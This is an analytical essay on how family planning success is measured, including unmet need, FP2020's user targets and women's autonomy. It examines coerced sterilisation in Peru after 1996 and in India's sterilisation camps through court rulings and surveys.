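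Some organisations use a broader definition. *Moving towards the goals of FP2020* (2016) explains that the FP2020 partnership measured unmet need for *modern* methods. If 50 of the 400 users rely on withdrawal or the rhythm method, this definition raises unmet need from 250 to 300, even if all 50 are content with their choice.

Specialists know about these problems but keep the measure largely because it is related to unintended births across whole populations. Westoff himself wrote in 1992 that few women at any time were "behaving irrationally" by wanting to avoid pregnancy and doing nothing about it. The measure does more harm when people use it to identify individual customers, as *Unmet need and intention to use as predictors of adoption of contraception* (2023) finds that programme staff, researchers and advocates do.

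Senderowicz and Maloney proposed splitting unmet need according to the reasons women give for not using contraception. In survey data from seven countries in sub-Saharan Africa, they found that lack of demand far outweighed lack of access, however they defined access. Karra (2024), in a comment on *Supply‐Side Versus Demand‐Side Unmet Need*, repeated the analysis, found errors in the calculations, and reported a smaller gap after correcting them.

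Critics such as Karra also doubt that supply and demand can be separated. Suppose a clinic stocks only injectables, and a woman avoids them because her sister bled for months while using them. If she tells an interviewer that she fears side effects, the analyst will record a lack of demand, even though she might have accepted a different method if the clinic had offered one. Some of the 125 women who do not want contraception might therefore accept another method, although it would be wrong to describe them as waiting for the injectables that the clinic has.

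### Why the figure suited both sides

In a 1994 article, Steven Sinding, John Ross and Allan Rosenfield asked whether governments would still reach their fertility goals if they dropped quotas and only served existing demand, as Sinding had proposed. They compared those goals with the contraceptive use that would result if every woman with an unmet need started using a method. In most of the countries they examined, meeting unmet need would more than achieve the government's goal. If they were right, those governments had no need to pressure anyone in order to lower fertility as much as they planned.

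This argument depends on how many of the women with an unmet need want a method, as the invented sample shows. In the sample, 40 per cent of the women use contraception. Suppose the government's fertility goal requires 55 per cent. Meeting all the unmet need would raise use to 65 per cent, but if only half of the women with an unmet need want a method, voluntary service raises it to only 52.5 per cent. The minister must then either accept a higher birth rate than planned or have staff press women who have said no. The comparison was a good argument against quotas in countries where unmet need was large, but it was less reassuring where reaching the goal depended on women who did not want contraception.

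Advocates usually left out that qualification. C-Fam's *"Unmet Need" 2.0* quotes the demographer John Cleland and colleagues, who wrote that at Cairo unmet need "replaced fertility reduction as the central justification" for investing in family planning. In 2007 the UN added unmet need to the Millennium Development Goals. The New Atlantis' *Is There an 'Unmet Need' for Family Planning?* describes a September 2014 billboard in New York's Times Square claiming that over 200 million women "want access to contraception but can't get it". The surveys had not established that all of these women wanted contraception, or that all of them were unable to get it.

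C-Fam, which opposes abortion, and Senderowicz, who supports access to it, make much the same criticism of the measure but draw different conclusions. C-Fam treats the inflated figure as a reason to distrust requests for money, while Senderowicz and Maloney want programmes to concentrate on the women who say they lack access to contraception.

The economist Lant Pritchett made a different objection in 1994. He compared fertility across countries with the number of children women said they wanted, and found that desired family size accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility. After he allowed for it, access to contraception and the strength of family planning programmes explained very little. This result could be misleading if women with many children say afterwards that they wanted them all, or if easy access to contraception changes how many children women want. Pritchett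 repeated the analysis in ways meant to remove both effects and reached the same conclusion.

John Bongaarts of the Population Council and other critics replied that many births can be unwanted even when desired and actual fertility are closely correlated across countries. If women in one country want five children and have six, while women in another want two and have three, desired family size explains the whole difference between the countries, yet every woman has had one more child than she wanted.

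Defenders of family planning also pointed to an experiment in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. From 1977, fieldworkers there visited women at home about every two weeks and offered them a choice of methods, while a neighbouring area had the usual government services. Fertility in the visited area soon fell to about a quarter below the neighbouring area's. Pritchett answered that the Matlab project spent far more per woman than any national programme could. So Matlab is good evidence that a well-funded service can lower birth rates among women who already want fewer children, but it does not show that ordinary programmes caused most of the fertility decline elsewhere.

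Pritchett's finding is a serious problem for a donor who funds contraception to reduce births. It matters much less to a donor who wants to help women avoid unwanted pregnancies, because that donor's programme can succeed without changing the national birth rate. If most women who wanted contraception already had it, the second donor could regard the job as largely done, while the first would start trying to change what women want. Senderowicz and Maloney found the first donor's reaction in a 2014 study of Ghana by Machiyama and Cleland, who concluded that resistance to contraception had become a larger cause of unmet need than lack of access, and recommended efforts "to popularize long-acting methods".

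### FP2020 and its 120 million users

In 2012 donors pledged $2.6 billion towards FP2020's goal of 120 million additional contraceptive users in 69 countries, according to *Thirty years after the Cairo declaration on population & development* (Horanieh, Witt and colleagues, 2025). FP2020's final report counted about 60 million additional users by July 2020, half the goal, for a total of about 320 million users in those countries.

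"Additional users" means the number of users at the end minus the number at the start. The number of women of childbearing age was growing, so part of the increase would have happened even if the share of women using contraception had stayed the same. The figure also does not distinguish women who chose a method gladly from those who accepted one under pressure or could not get one removed.

As safeguards, FP2020 set up a working group on rights and in 2014 published principles that included informed choice and women's autonomy. It also tracked whether providers had told women about side effects and other methods. This was useful because women cannot choose methods they have never heard of, but it would not detect a provider who described every method accurately and then refused to remove an implant.

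Between October 2020 and January 2021, Horanieh and colleagues interviewed 31 people who worked in or studied family planning. One advocate said there was "zero accountability" for the rights-based part of FP2020, and that nobody knew whether none or all of the 120 million users had been coerced. She was exaggerating, since FP2020 did collect some information on counselling, but she was right that the headline figure could not have revealed coercion. She also thought some of her allies at a large donor did not want to measure coercion because they feared opponents would use the results to cut family planning aid.

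The 120 million goal was not a client quota, because FP2020 did not set recruitment numbers for individual nurses. Governments need some estimate of future users to order supplies and train staff, and paragraph 7.12 of the Cairo programme forbids only quotas imposed on providers. But a global goal can become a client quota as it is passed down to clinics. A donor can make the goal a condition of a grant, the recipient can divide its promised users among districts, and a district manager can then ask each nurse why she is behind. Nurses then face the kind of pressure that Indian health workers faced in the 1970s.

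Interviewees described parts of this chain. A West African government official said that donors fund results and judge them by indicators. An employee of an international organisation said that missing a donor's goal could mean losing the next year's money. A European funding official had seen a proposal to raise modern contraceptive use in a community from 6 to 30 per cent in three months, which would be hard to do if providers waited for women to ask for contraception.

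These are the views of people who agreed to talk, many of whom the researchers found through other participants. Twenty-one of the 31 worked for global institutions or for organisations in Europe and North America, and none provided services to patients. Their views show that informed people thought the chain existed, but not how often it reached a clinic. FP2020 missed its goal by half, which suggests that pressure from the top was fairly weak. In 1976–77, when employees' pay depended on the sterilisation target, India's states reported nearly twice the target number.

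FP2030 emphasises reproductive choice and autonomy more than its predecessor, FP2020, did. Horanieh and colleagues welcome this but note that new measures of autonomy have not yet followed. Instead of setting a target for the number of contraceptive users, a programme could set one for the number of women who live near a clinic that offers several methods and removes implants on request, so that staff could meet it even if every woman declined contraception.

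### Pressure and refused removals

The most direct evidence that user targets affected patients comes from a 2019 study by Leigh Senderowicz, "I was obligated to accept". She held about fifty individual interviews and a series of group discussions with women in an unnamed sub-Saharan African country taking part in FP2020. The women described health workers who promoted some methods over others, exaggerated the dangers of not using contraception or gave false medical information. Some said providers had refused to remove a device or given them a long-acting method without their consent.

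Senderowicz sees these practices as a spectrum from biased advice to outright force. That is a broad use of "coercion", but the refusals and the procedures without consent are serious on any definition. Senderowicz and Nandagiri say the study linked this treatment to the pursuit of additional users. The women could describe what a nurse said and did, but were less able to know why. The nurse might have had a quota, or might have thought she knew better than her patient. Interviews with staff and copies of their instructions would help to distinguish between these explanations. Anonymity protected the women and the researchers, but makes it harder for others to compare the women's accounts with the country's policies.

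Research shows that women in other countries also have removal refused or delayed. A 2020 survey and interview study in Ghana and a 2021 interview study in western Kenya both examined what happened when women wanted a long-acting method removed. Barriers can include nurses urging women to wait, fees and a lack of trained staff. A funding official told Horanieh and colleagues about an organisation that had inserted 80,000 implants without providing for their removal, so some women had to travel for hours to find someone qualified. The account is unverified and comes from one person, but it shows how a programme can keep women on a method even when no nurse refuses to remove it.

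Interview studies like these show how refusals happen but are a poor measure of how common they are, because researchers often seek out women who have had difficulty. Extending the findings to all 69 FP2020 countries would require surveys in which researchers ask every implant user whether she has tried to have the implant removed and what happened.

### How much changed besides the words

Senderowicz and Nandagiri conclude, partly from a comparison of mission statements, that feminist practices are largely absent from family planning programmes despite their feminist language. The International Women's Health Coalition, a feminist organisation, describes a "just and sustainable" world in which people have power over their lives, and mentions finite resources. The Population Council lists reproductive rights, empowered adolescents, gender equality and climate justice. PSI, a large supplier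 of contraceptives, says that meeting unmet need is fundamental both to women's rights and to the sustainability of their communities.

The striking similarity could mean that population organisations borrowed feminist vocabulary while keeping their old aims, or that they came to share some feminist views. The feminist group's mention of finite resources suggests that borrowing went both ways. Public statements cannot show which explanation is right, because a population organisation could have written them in either case.

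A framework for "voluntary, human rights-based family planning" that Senderowicz and Nandagiri cite is better evidence, because lower fertility is one of its key outcomes. If success includes a fall in births, a service that fully respects women who want large families will look less successful than one that persuades them to have fewer children.

The main case is a project around Lake Victoria that combined fisheries management with family planning in Uganda and Kenya from 2011 to 2017. Pathfinder International, an American family planning organisation, led it with money from donors including USAID and the MacArthur and Packard foundations. In its briefing document, the project attributed the decline of the fisheries to unsustainable fishing and farming and to demand from a rapidly growing population, and promised to improve reproductive health and conservation together.

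Senderowicz and Nandagiri object that the project ignored other causes of the damage, such as fertiliser and manure washing into the lake, industrial pollution and the spread of water hyacinth, an invasive plant. They argue that offering contraception as a remedy implied that poor Black women were to blame for the loss of fish. Their criticism is persuasive about the project's stated aim, since a planner who cared only about women's health would have had no reason to choose communities because their fisheries were failing.

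The case is weaker as evidence about practice. Senderowicz and Nandagiri do not report that clinics around the lake had quotas, misled women or refused to remove implants. A woman there who had wanted contraception for years and could now get it from a nearby clinic was better off, even if she would have disliked the briefing document.

In 2009, Bongaarts and Sinding defended family planning programmes against earlier critics, and Senderowicz and Nandagiri cite this defence as an example of treating coercion as rare. The defenders' best argument is that no FP2020 programme described in this literature resembles India's in 1976. Senderowicz and Nandagiri can reply that the absence of mass force is a low standard, and they are right. But their claim that feminist practices are largely absent, like the claim that coercion is rare, is about frequency, and a few interview studies cannot establish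 it.

### Asking women what they want

Surveys that ask women directly whether they want to use contraception can help settle how common unwanted use is. Gausman, Saggurti and colleagues (2025), in *[Un]met Need and [Un]wanted Family Planning*, surveyed 4,794 women in Argentina, Ghana and India in 2020 and 2021. They asked the usual questions about having children, then asked whether each woman wanted to be using a method now. Of the 1,929 women with complete answers to both, 33.4 per cent had an unmet need inferred from their wishes about children, but only 11.5 per cent said they wanted a method and were not using one.

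Women's answers about wanting children were a poor guide to whether they wanted to use contraception. Among women who wanted no more children, 23 per cent did not want to use contraception, and in Ghana the figure was 46 per cent. Some women who wanted a pregnancy within nine months still wanted to use contraception for the time being.

About 2.5 per cent of the users, 53 women, said they did not want to be using a method. Their most common reason was infrequent sex, and many relied on condoms or other methods they could stop by themselves, so clinics had probably not coerced most of them. The results from India are more worrying, because ten of the 19 unwilling users there had a long-acting reversible method, compared with 12 per cent of willing users. Gausman and colleagues think this may point to coercion but say their data cannot show it, since a woman may also have changed her mind and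 not yet gone back to the clinic.

*Psychosocial determinants of contraceptive desire and use among sexually-active adolescent girls* (2025) reports a survey of 2,327 such girls in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 866 who were using contraception, 54 (about 6 per cent) did not want to be. Nearly five times as many girls, 261, wanted a method but were not using one. The pattern was similar in the comparison by Gausman and colleagues, where 222 women wanted a method they did not have and 27 were using one they did not want.

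These results count against the strongest version of Senderowicz and Nandagiri's thesis, because women in these samples more often went without contraception they wanted than used contraception they did not want. Still, if 2.5 per cent of FP2020's 320 million users were unwilling, which nobody has shown, that would be eight million women. The samples also have limits, since the Argentine interviewers met women leaving health facilities and so missed those who stayed away, and the Indian sample was richer than the country as a whole.

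A question about what a woman wants today can also miss pressure in the past. A woman who accepted an implant after a nurse frightened her may since have got used to it and tell the interviewer that she wants it. To detect such pressure, Senderowicz developed a measure of contraceptive autonomy with three parts. A choice is free if nobody pressured the woman, full if she had a wide range of methods to choose from, and informed if she knew enough about them, including their side effects. A woman who chooses not to use contraception can score as well as one who uses it. Senderowicz and colleagues tried the measure in a survey of 3,929 women in Burkina Faso, according to *The State of Person‐Centered Measurement for Family Planning Need and Use* (Speizer, Sully and colleagues, 2025).

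The full measure needs 17 questions. In *Rethinking family planning success metrics*, Hellwig and Barros (2026) also describe a 15-question scale from Nigeria and Uganda, which covers women's beliefs about their rights and their control over whether to use a method. They think neither is likely to enter the large national surveys soon, because both take up interview time and researchers would have to check that the questions mean the same thing across languages and countries.

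A shorter alternative, preference-aligned fertility management, uses a handful of questions to record whether a woman's use or non-use of contraception matches what she says she currently wants. It does not test where the preference came from. If a health worker has falsely told a woman that IUDs travel to the heart, and she therefore wants injections and gets them, the measure counts her as a success even though she has not made an informed choice. Hellwig and Barros suggest choosing a few core questions from the existing scales and trying them in national surveys.

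They also suggest looking at which methods women use. In Niger, married women with more social independence were about half as likely as others to rely on injections, which a health worker usually gives, and about twice as likely to use the pill. This gives an inspector a reason to ask whether clinics offered the less independent women anything other than injections, though it does not prove that anyone pushed them towards that method.

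Researchers have begun to collect such information, though often as a supplement to the older measures. *Postpartum integration of infant vaccines and contraception through gender transformative programming* (2026), a trial in India, included a 14-question scale of reproductive autonomy that asks about decision-making, communication and freedom from coercion. The scale was a secondary outcome, after the primary outcome of whether women used contraception.

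## National programmes after Cairo: Peru and India

Peru and India both accepted the Cairo programme, and in 1996 both remade their family planning services. Peru started a programme with the stated purpose of widening access to contraception, and India dropped the client quotas it had set for about thirty years. Judges later examined what health workers in each country did, so the evidence includes internal memoranda, medical records and sworn statements as well as surveys.

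### Peru's new programme

Peruvian law did not accept sterilisation as a method of family planning until September 1995, when President Alberto Fujimori's supporters in Congress changed it. That month Fujimori was one of the few male leaders to speak at the UN's women's conference in Beijing. He said that Peruvian women should decide their own futures, and that poor women should have the contraception that richer women could already buy. He also attacked the Catholic bishops, who opposed the change in the law.

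Many Peruvian feminists had campaigned for such a policy and welcomed it. Women's organisations later joined officials and donors on a committee to follow up the Cairo agreement, and one of these organisations, Movimiento Manuela Ramos, ran a large reproductive health project with USAID money. Their support was reasonable given what they knew in 1995, because a woman who wanted no more children and could not pay a private doctor had gained an option that the public health service had not offered her.

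Peru's Ministry of Health approved the National Reproductive Health and Family Planning Programme in February 1996. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on the programme in *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú*, a judgment dated 25 November 2025 and announced on 5 March 2026. The judges quote the ministry's resolution founding the programme, which opens with the aim of population growth suited to the country's development. The ministry wrote that it needed rules guaranteeing the right to reproductive health to secure that aim. Officials had therefore included the right as a means to a demographic goal.

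Peru told the Court that it had set up the programme to honour its Beijing commitments. The judges answered that many of the programme's goals were percentages of women whom staff had to reach. Every woman who gave birth or received care for an abortion or miscarriage in a health facility was to leave using a contraceptive, so a woman who made an informed choice to use none would count as a failure to meet the goal. The programme also aimed to have at least half of all women of childbearing age, 70 per cent of those with a partner and 60 per cent of adolescents with a partner using modern methods.

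### From unmet need to client quotas

In March 1998 the ministry told Peru's Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints against the state, that it had based its goals on estimates of unmet demand for contraception. It denied setting quotas for clinics or individual staff, or punishing anyone for missing them, but staff in the regions had received different instructions.

In Huancavelica, a poor highland region, a ministry notice required permanent staff to recruit two patients each for sterilisation every month, and staff on other contracts to recruit three. They would get no fee because the work was compulsory. Staff who recruited enough patients would earn a certificate that counted towards their careers, and health centres could win prizes, including one for sterilising people at the lowest cost. In Piura, on the north coast, a memorandum of 11 October 1997 required an employee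 to recruit two patients that month or lose their contract.

Even two patients a month would soon have exceeded the number of women near a small rural post who already wanted the operation.

President Fujimori followed the number of operations. His health ministers wrote to him about targets, expected monthly averages and the rising total. On 10 July 1997 the minister told him that the ministry should at least keep up its current pace until November, because December was a month of "low production". Peru's medical association reported in 1998 that, according to witnesses, central officials had said the targets came from the highest political level.

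Some staff passed the pressure on to patients. Women leaders from farming communities told a newspaper that nurses waited at rural fairs, asked women how many children they had, and cut the food rations of those who refused sterilisation. The rations came from Panfar, a nutrition programme for families at high risk, and the families were already entitled to them, so withholding them was a threat. Elsewhere staff offered extra food to women who agreed, which a hungry family would have found hard to turn down. Women also told the Ombudsman that staff had threatened them with fines and prison.

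### Whom surgeons sterilised, and how many without consent

The Court puts the number sterilised at 314,605 women and 24,563 men, so men made up less than 8 per cent. In a 2021 report, Peru's justice ministry acknowledged that thousands of women had undergone the operation without valid consent, through deception, coercion or serious threats. Most of them were Indigenous, very poor, or from rural areas and the outskirts of cities. The judges concluded that the programme was a state policy of mass sterilisation, aimed mainly at women who were vulnerable because of their ethnicity and poverty. They cite a speech Fujimori gave in June 1999, at the UN General Assembly's five-year review of the Cairo programme, as evidence that officials wanted to limit births among the poor.

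Not every operation was necessarily forced. In *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*, a report for the news agency IPS, Jara (2026) writes that the state sterilised more than 300,000 women without their consent. The Court made the weaker claim that surgeons "often" operated without valid consent, according to its official summary. Other figures are much smaller because they count different things.

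| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 314,605 | Women sterilised, according to a congressional inquiry |
| 217,446 | Sterilisations of women from 1996 to 1998, according to the Ombudsman |
| 4,172 | Victims whom prosecutors identified by name in 2026 |
| 2,074 | Complaints that prosecutors closed together in 2009 |
| 1,715 | Women whom prosecutors considered probable victims in 2020 |
| 157 | Cases in the Ombudsman's second report |

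The two largest numbers include all operations, whether or not the woman wanted one. The dates covered by the first are unclear because the judges tie it to the programme in one passage and to the years 1990 to 1999 in another, so it may include operations from before 1996. The smaller numbers include only women who complained or whom prosecutors found. A Quechua speaker in a remote village might never have complained, or even known that she could. Nobody has measured the true number of forced sterilisations, but it is probably well above 4,172.

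The Ombudsman's staff interviewed 56 women about how they had come to have the operation. About a third said that the method had been imposed on them. Some of these women meant that the clinic had no alternative, such as the injection they had asked for. One said she had tried to escape. Another said that when staff gave her the anaesthetic, she thought they were taking samples for a test. Thirty-five of the 56 had signed an authorisation, two of them after the surgery. The investigators also checked 90 operations from the period when an official consent form was in force. Staff had used that form in 19 of them and had filled it in completely in 11.

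These women all came from cases under investigation, so their answers cannot show what happened to the rest. Many other women presumably wanted the operation, which had been hard to get before 1995. The UN committee on discrimination against women took this view in 2002, when it asked Peru to keep offering sterilisation to women who chose it with full information.

### Celia Ramos

Celia Ramos was 34 and lived in La Legua, a village in Piura, with her husband, three young daughters and other relatives. In June 1997 she went to the village health post for dental treatment. Nurses and nursing assistants then came to her house several times to persuade her to have her tubes tied. Her eldest daughter, then ten, told the Court that her mother did not want the operation and sometimes had the family say she was out.

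Ramos signed a form on 1 July. Two days later she went to the health post, telling her mother she would not be long. The team started at ten, in a room that staff had converted for the purpose, and spent about twenty minutes on each patient. Ramos was the fourteenth of fifteen women that day, and the team reached her at half past two.

Towards the end of the operation Ramos had a severe allergic reaction. The post lacked the drugs and equipment to treat it, and a witness heard the doctor shouting at nurses to buy medicine from the nearest pharmacy. She stopped breathing. By the time she reached intensive care in the city of Piura, about an hour and a half later, she was in a coma. Her relatives reported that staff at the post showed them a tumour they claimed to have removed. The medical team admitted the next day that there had been no tumour. Ramos died on 22 July.

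The minister's letter about keeping up the pace of operations is dated a week after her surgery. Less than three months after her death, her region's health authorities issued the memorandum that threatened an employee's contract.

Her husband filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors three days after she died. A prosecutor closed the case that December because a late post-mortem had not established the cause of death and because her husband had signed a settlement with the regional health office. The Ombudsman considered the closure illegal because prosecutors could not drop serious charges against public officials in this way. After a medical review, the Ombudsman also concluded that the sterilisation had led to her death.

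### Why her signature was not consent

Peru gave the Court the form Ramos had signed as proof that she had consented. In it, she declared that she knew about other contraceptives, that another pregnancy would seriously endanger her health, and that the operation would prevent pregnancy. The judges accepted that she had signed the form before the operation. They held that consent must also be free, full and informed, and that hers met none of these requirements.

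Ramos had signed the wrong consent form, one that did not mention complications or the right to withdraw. The programme's own form required a patient to confirm that she understood the alternatives, the procedure, its risks and its permanence, and that she could change her mind without losing other services. Staff had recorded Ramos as having "high reproductive risk", but the judges found no record that anyone had told her which examination this assessment was based on or explained the dangers of the surgery to her.

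The judges also gave weight to the nurses' position. The nurses were public employees with quotas to fill, and they had gone repeatedly to the home of a poor woman with less education than they had and told her what she ought to do. The Court called this coercion and described the operation as a forced sterilisation.

That is a wider use of "coercion" than Alan Wertheimer's, since nothing in the Court's account shows that the nurses threatened to take anything away from her. They wore her down after she had already refused, and gave her a medical reason that nobody had properly explained. Someone who reserves the word for threats can still agree that her signature did not count as consent, because she did not have the facts she needed to decide.

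### Who exposed the programme

The first public reports came in July 1996, when a document surfaced that described incentives for sterilisation. The health minister promised to punish those responsible if the document proved genuine, but the number of sterilisations continued to increase.

Much of the later evidence came from feminists. Giulia Tamayo, a lawyer with the women's rights network CLADEM, collected testimony and internal papers from the regions. CLADEM published them in April 1999 as *Nada Personal* ("Nothing Personal"), and the Court took both the Huancavelica notice and the Piura memorandum from that report. Newspapers had printed women's accounts in December 1997, and the Catholic bishops issued their own report in January 1998.

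The political scientist Christina Ewig found that Peruvian feminists disagreed over how loudly to protest. The bishops opposed all modern contraception, and some women's groups feared that women would lose the services they had just won if there were a scandal. Groups that worked with the government also risked losing access to it. The alliance made at Cairo therefore delayed some criticism but did not prevent it. The Ombudsman, who began investigating in June 1997, gave women a place to complain that was independent of both the health ministry and the Church.

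Foreign donors supported the wider programme. USAID was a major funder of family planning in Peru and supplied food for Panfar. Its officials told the US Congress in 1998 that American money had not paid for the sterilisation campaigns. This may be true of the surgery, but if nurses did withhold Panfar rations, they were using American food as a threat. Peru claimed in court that UN agencies and the World Health Organization had congratulated it on the programme, but the press notes it submitted were about praise for its work on poverty, social spending and access to health care. In 2002 UNFPA published a statement saying that it had expressed strong concerns to the health minister, and it recommended investigations.

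The American response to Peru produced a binding rule, the Tiahrt Amendment, which Congress passed in October 1998. It forbids projects that use US family planning money to set quotas for clients, pay people to accept contraception, reward staff for meeting quotas, or deny benefits to anyone who refuses. USAID must report violations to Congress. The Cairo delegates had only discouraged payments, and they could not cut off a programme's money.

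### The rules of 1998

On 26 January 1998 Peru's Ombudsman recommended that the health ministry stop campaigns devoted only to sterilisation, replace its recruitment targets and compensate those it had harmed. Within six weeks the ministry had accepted most of the recommendations, though it had not yet changed its targets for contraceptive coverage. It rewrote its goal for women leaving hospital so that all of them would receive counselling and only those who wished would start a method, which meant staff could meet the goal even if every woman declined.

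The ministry also rewrote its surgical manual. Patients had to attend two counselling sessions, one on all contraceptive methods and one on the permanence of sterilisation, and then wait at least 72 hours before the operation. They were to receive a leaflet about the risks when they signed. In September 1999 the ministry banned every form of pressure or manipulation.

Sterilisations fell steeply in 1998. The Ombudsman counted 217,446 operations on women, about 82,000 of them in 1996, 110,000 in 1997 and 26,000 in 1998. The death rate fell from 11.5 per 100,000 operations in 1996 to 3.8 in 1998, though these rates are uncertain because there were so few deaths. The ministry had claimed a rate of 4 throughout.

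The fall cannot all be attributed to the new rules, because newspapers had already exposed the quotas and nervous managers may have cancelled campaigns before the ministry acted. Part of the fall may also have come from women who wanted the operation but could no longer get it. Still, a drop of three-quarters in one year suggests that the earlier numbers depended heavily on campaigns and recruiting.

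Abuses did not stop at once. Staff at a health centre in La Encañada, in the northern highlands, had been pressing an Indigenous woman, María Mamérita Mestanza, to be sterilised since 1996. She gave in, and surgeons operated on 27 March 1998, three weeks after the ministry announced the changes. Nobody had examined her beforehand, and she died of an infection within days. In a 2003 settlement, Peru admitted responsibility for her death. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigates complaints before they reach the Court, heard in 1999 that mass sterilisations were continuing and were often forced.

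A patient could waive the waiting period in writing, and staff could skip it if a medical assessment showed "high reproductive risk". Ramos's file carried this label, so the new rule might not have given her any more time. A doctor who had advised the Ombudsman told the Court that doctors repeatedly used such a diagnosis to justify sterilising women without consent, especially during caesareans.

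### The criminal case

No court has convicted Fujimori, who died in 2024, or any of his health ministers for the sterilisations. In 2002 a congressional committee accused them of crimes including genocide, but Congress shelved the accusation the following year. Prosecutors opened an investigation in 2002, closed it in 2009 on the ground that too much time had passed, reopened it in 2011 and closed it again in 2016, but it later resumed. The Inter-American Court held that a delay of 23 years was excessive even for a complicated case, and ordered Peru to advance the investigation of Ramos's death and to try those responsible where the evidence allowed.

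On 22 October 2026 prosecutors again closed the investigation as time-barred. Jara reports that their file runs to 6,100 pages and names 4,172 victims and 52 people under investigation. The prosecutors accepted that surgeons had operated systematically and without consent in 22 of Peru's 24 departments, which would make the sterilisations a crime against humanity. International law sets no time limit for such crimes, but a law passed by Peru's Congress in 2024 bars prosecution of those committed before July 2002.

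Lawyers for the victims are challenging the closure in Peru and have asked the Inter-American Court to examine it. According to Jara, they argue that the 2025 judgment forbids Peru to rely on time limits or amnesties. The Court can demand an explanation, call a hearing or issue a further order. It has no police or prosecutors, so any trial would depend on the Peruvian authorities.

### India without central quotas

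India's government withdrew its national quotas in April 1996, after trying the change in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and selected districts elsewhere. It told health workers to find out what families in their area wanted and plan the year's work accordingly. The National Population Policy of 2000 promised voluntary and informed choice, and also set a demographic goal of reducing fertility to replacement level by 2010. The Cairo delegates had agreed that governments could set such goals for a country but not for individual clinics.

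Many state health departments nevertheless continued to give districts sterilisation targets, which managers called "expected levels of achievement". Some states also penalised large families. Haryana barred people with more than two children from holding office in village councils, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2003.

Payments for sterilisation also continued. From 2014 the government paid women Rs 1,400 and men Rs 2,000 to be sterilised in public facilities in eleven states, and it later offered more in districts with high fertility. Community health workers, who earn much of their income from task-based fees, received a fee for each person they brought in and could earn a further Rs 1,000 when a couple with no more than two children chose sterilisation. Even workers without a quota therefore had a financial reason to recommend the operation over the pill.

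### The sterilisation camps

Campaigners petitioned India's Supreme Court twice. Ramakant Rai of Healthwatch Forum, which the Indian news site Scroll.in describes as a network of health advocacy organisations, filed the first petition. In March 2005 the judges ordered states to approve surgeons, use a checklist for each patient and set up committees to monitor quality. The central government then wrote manuals on standards, quality and how to run camps, where visiting surgeons operate on many women in a day.

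On the night of 7 January 2012, one surgeon sterilised 53 women in two hours at a school in Araria district, Bihar. Devika Biswas, a health activist from the district, investigated with a journalist and brought the second petition. Justice Madan Lokur set out her findings in the Supreme Court's judgment of 14 September 2016, *Devika Biswas versus Union of India & Ors*. The women lay on school desks while the surgeon worked by torchlight without running water. If he had gloves, he did not change them. Nobody had tested the women beforehand or told them about the risks. State officials who looked into some of the complaints found that the camp had given out expired medicine, but otherwise judged it a success.

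Biswas also presented reports from other states. In Bundi district, Rajasthan, researchers interviewed 749 women who had been through the programme in 2009–10. Almost 88 per cent said nobody had told them about possible complications or failure, and a significant number had not learned that the operation was permanent. In Kerala, which had resisted the pressure of the 1970s better than most states, members of a small tribe said health workers had told them sterilisation was compulsory.

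Four states had failed to answer the specific allegations, so the judges assumed that the camps had been badly run. They did not hear witnesses to test these reports. The judgment is strong evidence that governments could not account for what had happened, but weaker evidence of how often it happened.

Judges gave the petition their full attention only in January 2015, nearly three years after Biswas filed it. Two months earlier, on 8 and 10 November 2014, surgeons had sterilised 137 women at four camps in Bilaspur district, Chhattisgarh, and 13 died. At one camp a single surgeon operated on 83 women in a few hours, although the limit was 30 a day.

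The surgery may not have caused all the deaths. Another 37 people fell ill with the same symptoms without having had an operation, and five of them died. The state linked those five deaths to an antibiotic, Ciprocin 500, and prosecutors charged its makers and suppliers as well as a surgeon. Bilaspur shows that haste and poor supplies put women's lives at risk, but it does not by itself show that anyone forced the women to come.

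### What the Supreme Court ordered

Lokur and his colleague held that the constitutional right to life includes the freedom to choose sterilisation with informed consent and without coercion. They ordered states to put the checklist into local languages. A doctor and a trained counsellor must both certify that the patient has understood it, and she must have about an hour to change her mind. State quality committees must publish annual reports with details of every inquiry into a death. They gave the central government three years to end the camps.

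An hour is a short time for a woman who has travelled to a clinic, fasted and perhaps already been promised money. Peru had required three days. The judges wrote that consent should not be "incentivized", but they left the payments in place and asked only that officials reconsider their effect on poor people.

The judges were milder still on sterilisation targets. The central government denied setting any, but the judges thought an informal system existed and warned that it could lead staff to sterilise people against their will. They left it to the "good sense" of each state not to set targets, and this part of the order included no penalty for a district manager who set one.

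The central government's main defence drew on the new language of health. It argued that sterilisation was a matter of public health, which India's constitution gives to the states, and was therefore not its responsibility. Lokur rejected this, citing another entry in the constitution, "Population Control and Family Planning", which Parliament had added during the Emergency and which makes the subject a responsibility shared by the central government and the states. He told the government to stop "passing the buck". The judges thus relied on the old language of population control to hold ministers responsible for women's rights.

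### What improved in India and what did not

The government told the judges that deaths after sterilisation had fallen from 140 in 2014–15 to 113 in 2015–16. It also gave a lower figure, 89, from a different database. But Biswas had found at least 363 deaths in 2010–13, or about 120 a year, so the fall was mostly a return to the earlier level after the year of the Bilaspur camps. Reported failures of the operation fell much further, from 5,928 to 2,093 in a year. Officials also interviewed more than 100,000 patients as they left clinics.

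Five states, including Chhattisgarh, said they had stopped holding camps. Biswas doubted such claims, telling Scroll.in after the ruling that almost all sterilisations still took place in camps, whatever the records might show. This is one experienced activist's judgment, but a health department that relabels a camp as a "fixed day service" and brings in the same visiting surgeon will improve its figures without changing anything for the women.

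India's national family health surveys show that the share of married women using a modern method of contraception rose from 48 to 56.5 per cent between 2015–16 and 2019–21. Condoms and pills accounted for more than half of the increase. Among women who had recently been sterilised or had started on the pill, an IUD or injections, the share who had heard about side effects rose from 47 to 62 per cent. These are real gains, though more than a third of these women had still not received this basic information.

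Female sterilisation remained the main method, used by 36 per cent of married women in the earlier survey and 38 per cent in the later one. Only 0.3 per cent relied on a husband's vasectomy. Lokur suggested that lower payments to men might partly explain this gap, but the national payment rates had been higher for men than for women since 2007. Many Indian women have the children they want while they are young and then choose sterilisation, so a high level of sterilisation does not prove that women were pressured. It would be more reassuring if they had had more methods to choose from. The public programme did not add injectable contraceptives nationally until 2017, more than twenty years after Cairo.

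Practice has improved greatly since the Emergency, and no state now withholds wages and rations on a mass scale to make people undergo sterilisation. Most of that change came in 1977, when voters removed the government responsible. The abolition of quotas in 1996 removed the central order behind the pressure, but local targets, fees for recruiters and per-case payments to surgeons remained.

### Rules, complaints and independent organisations

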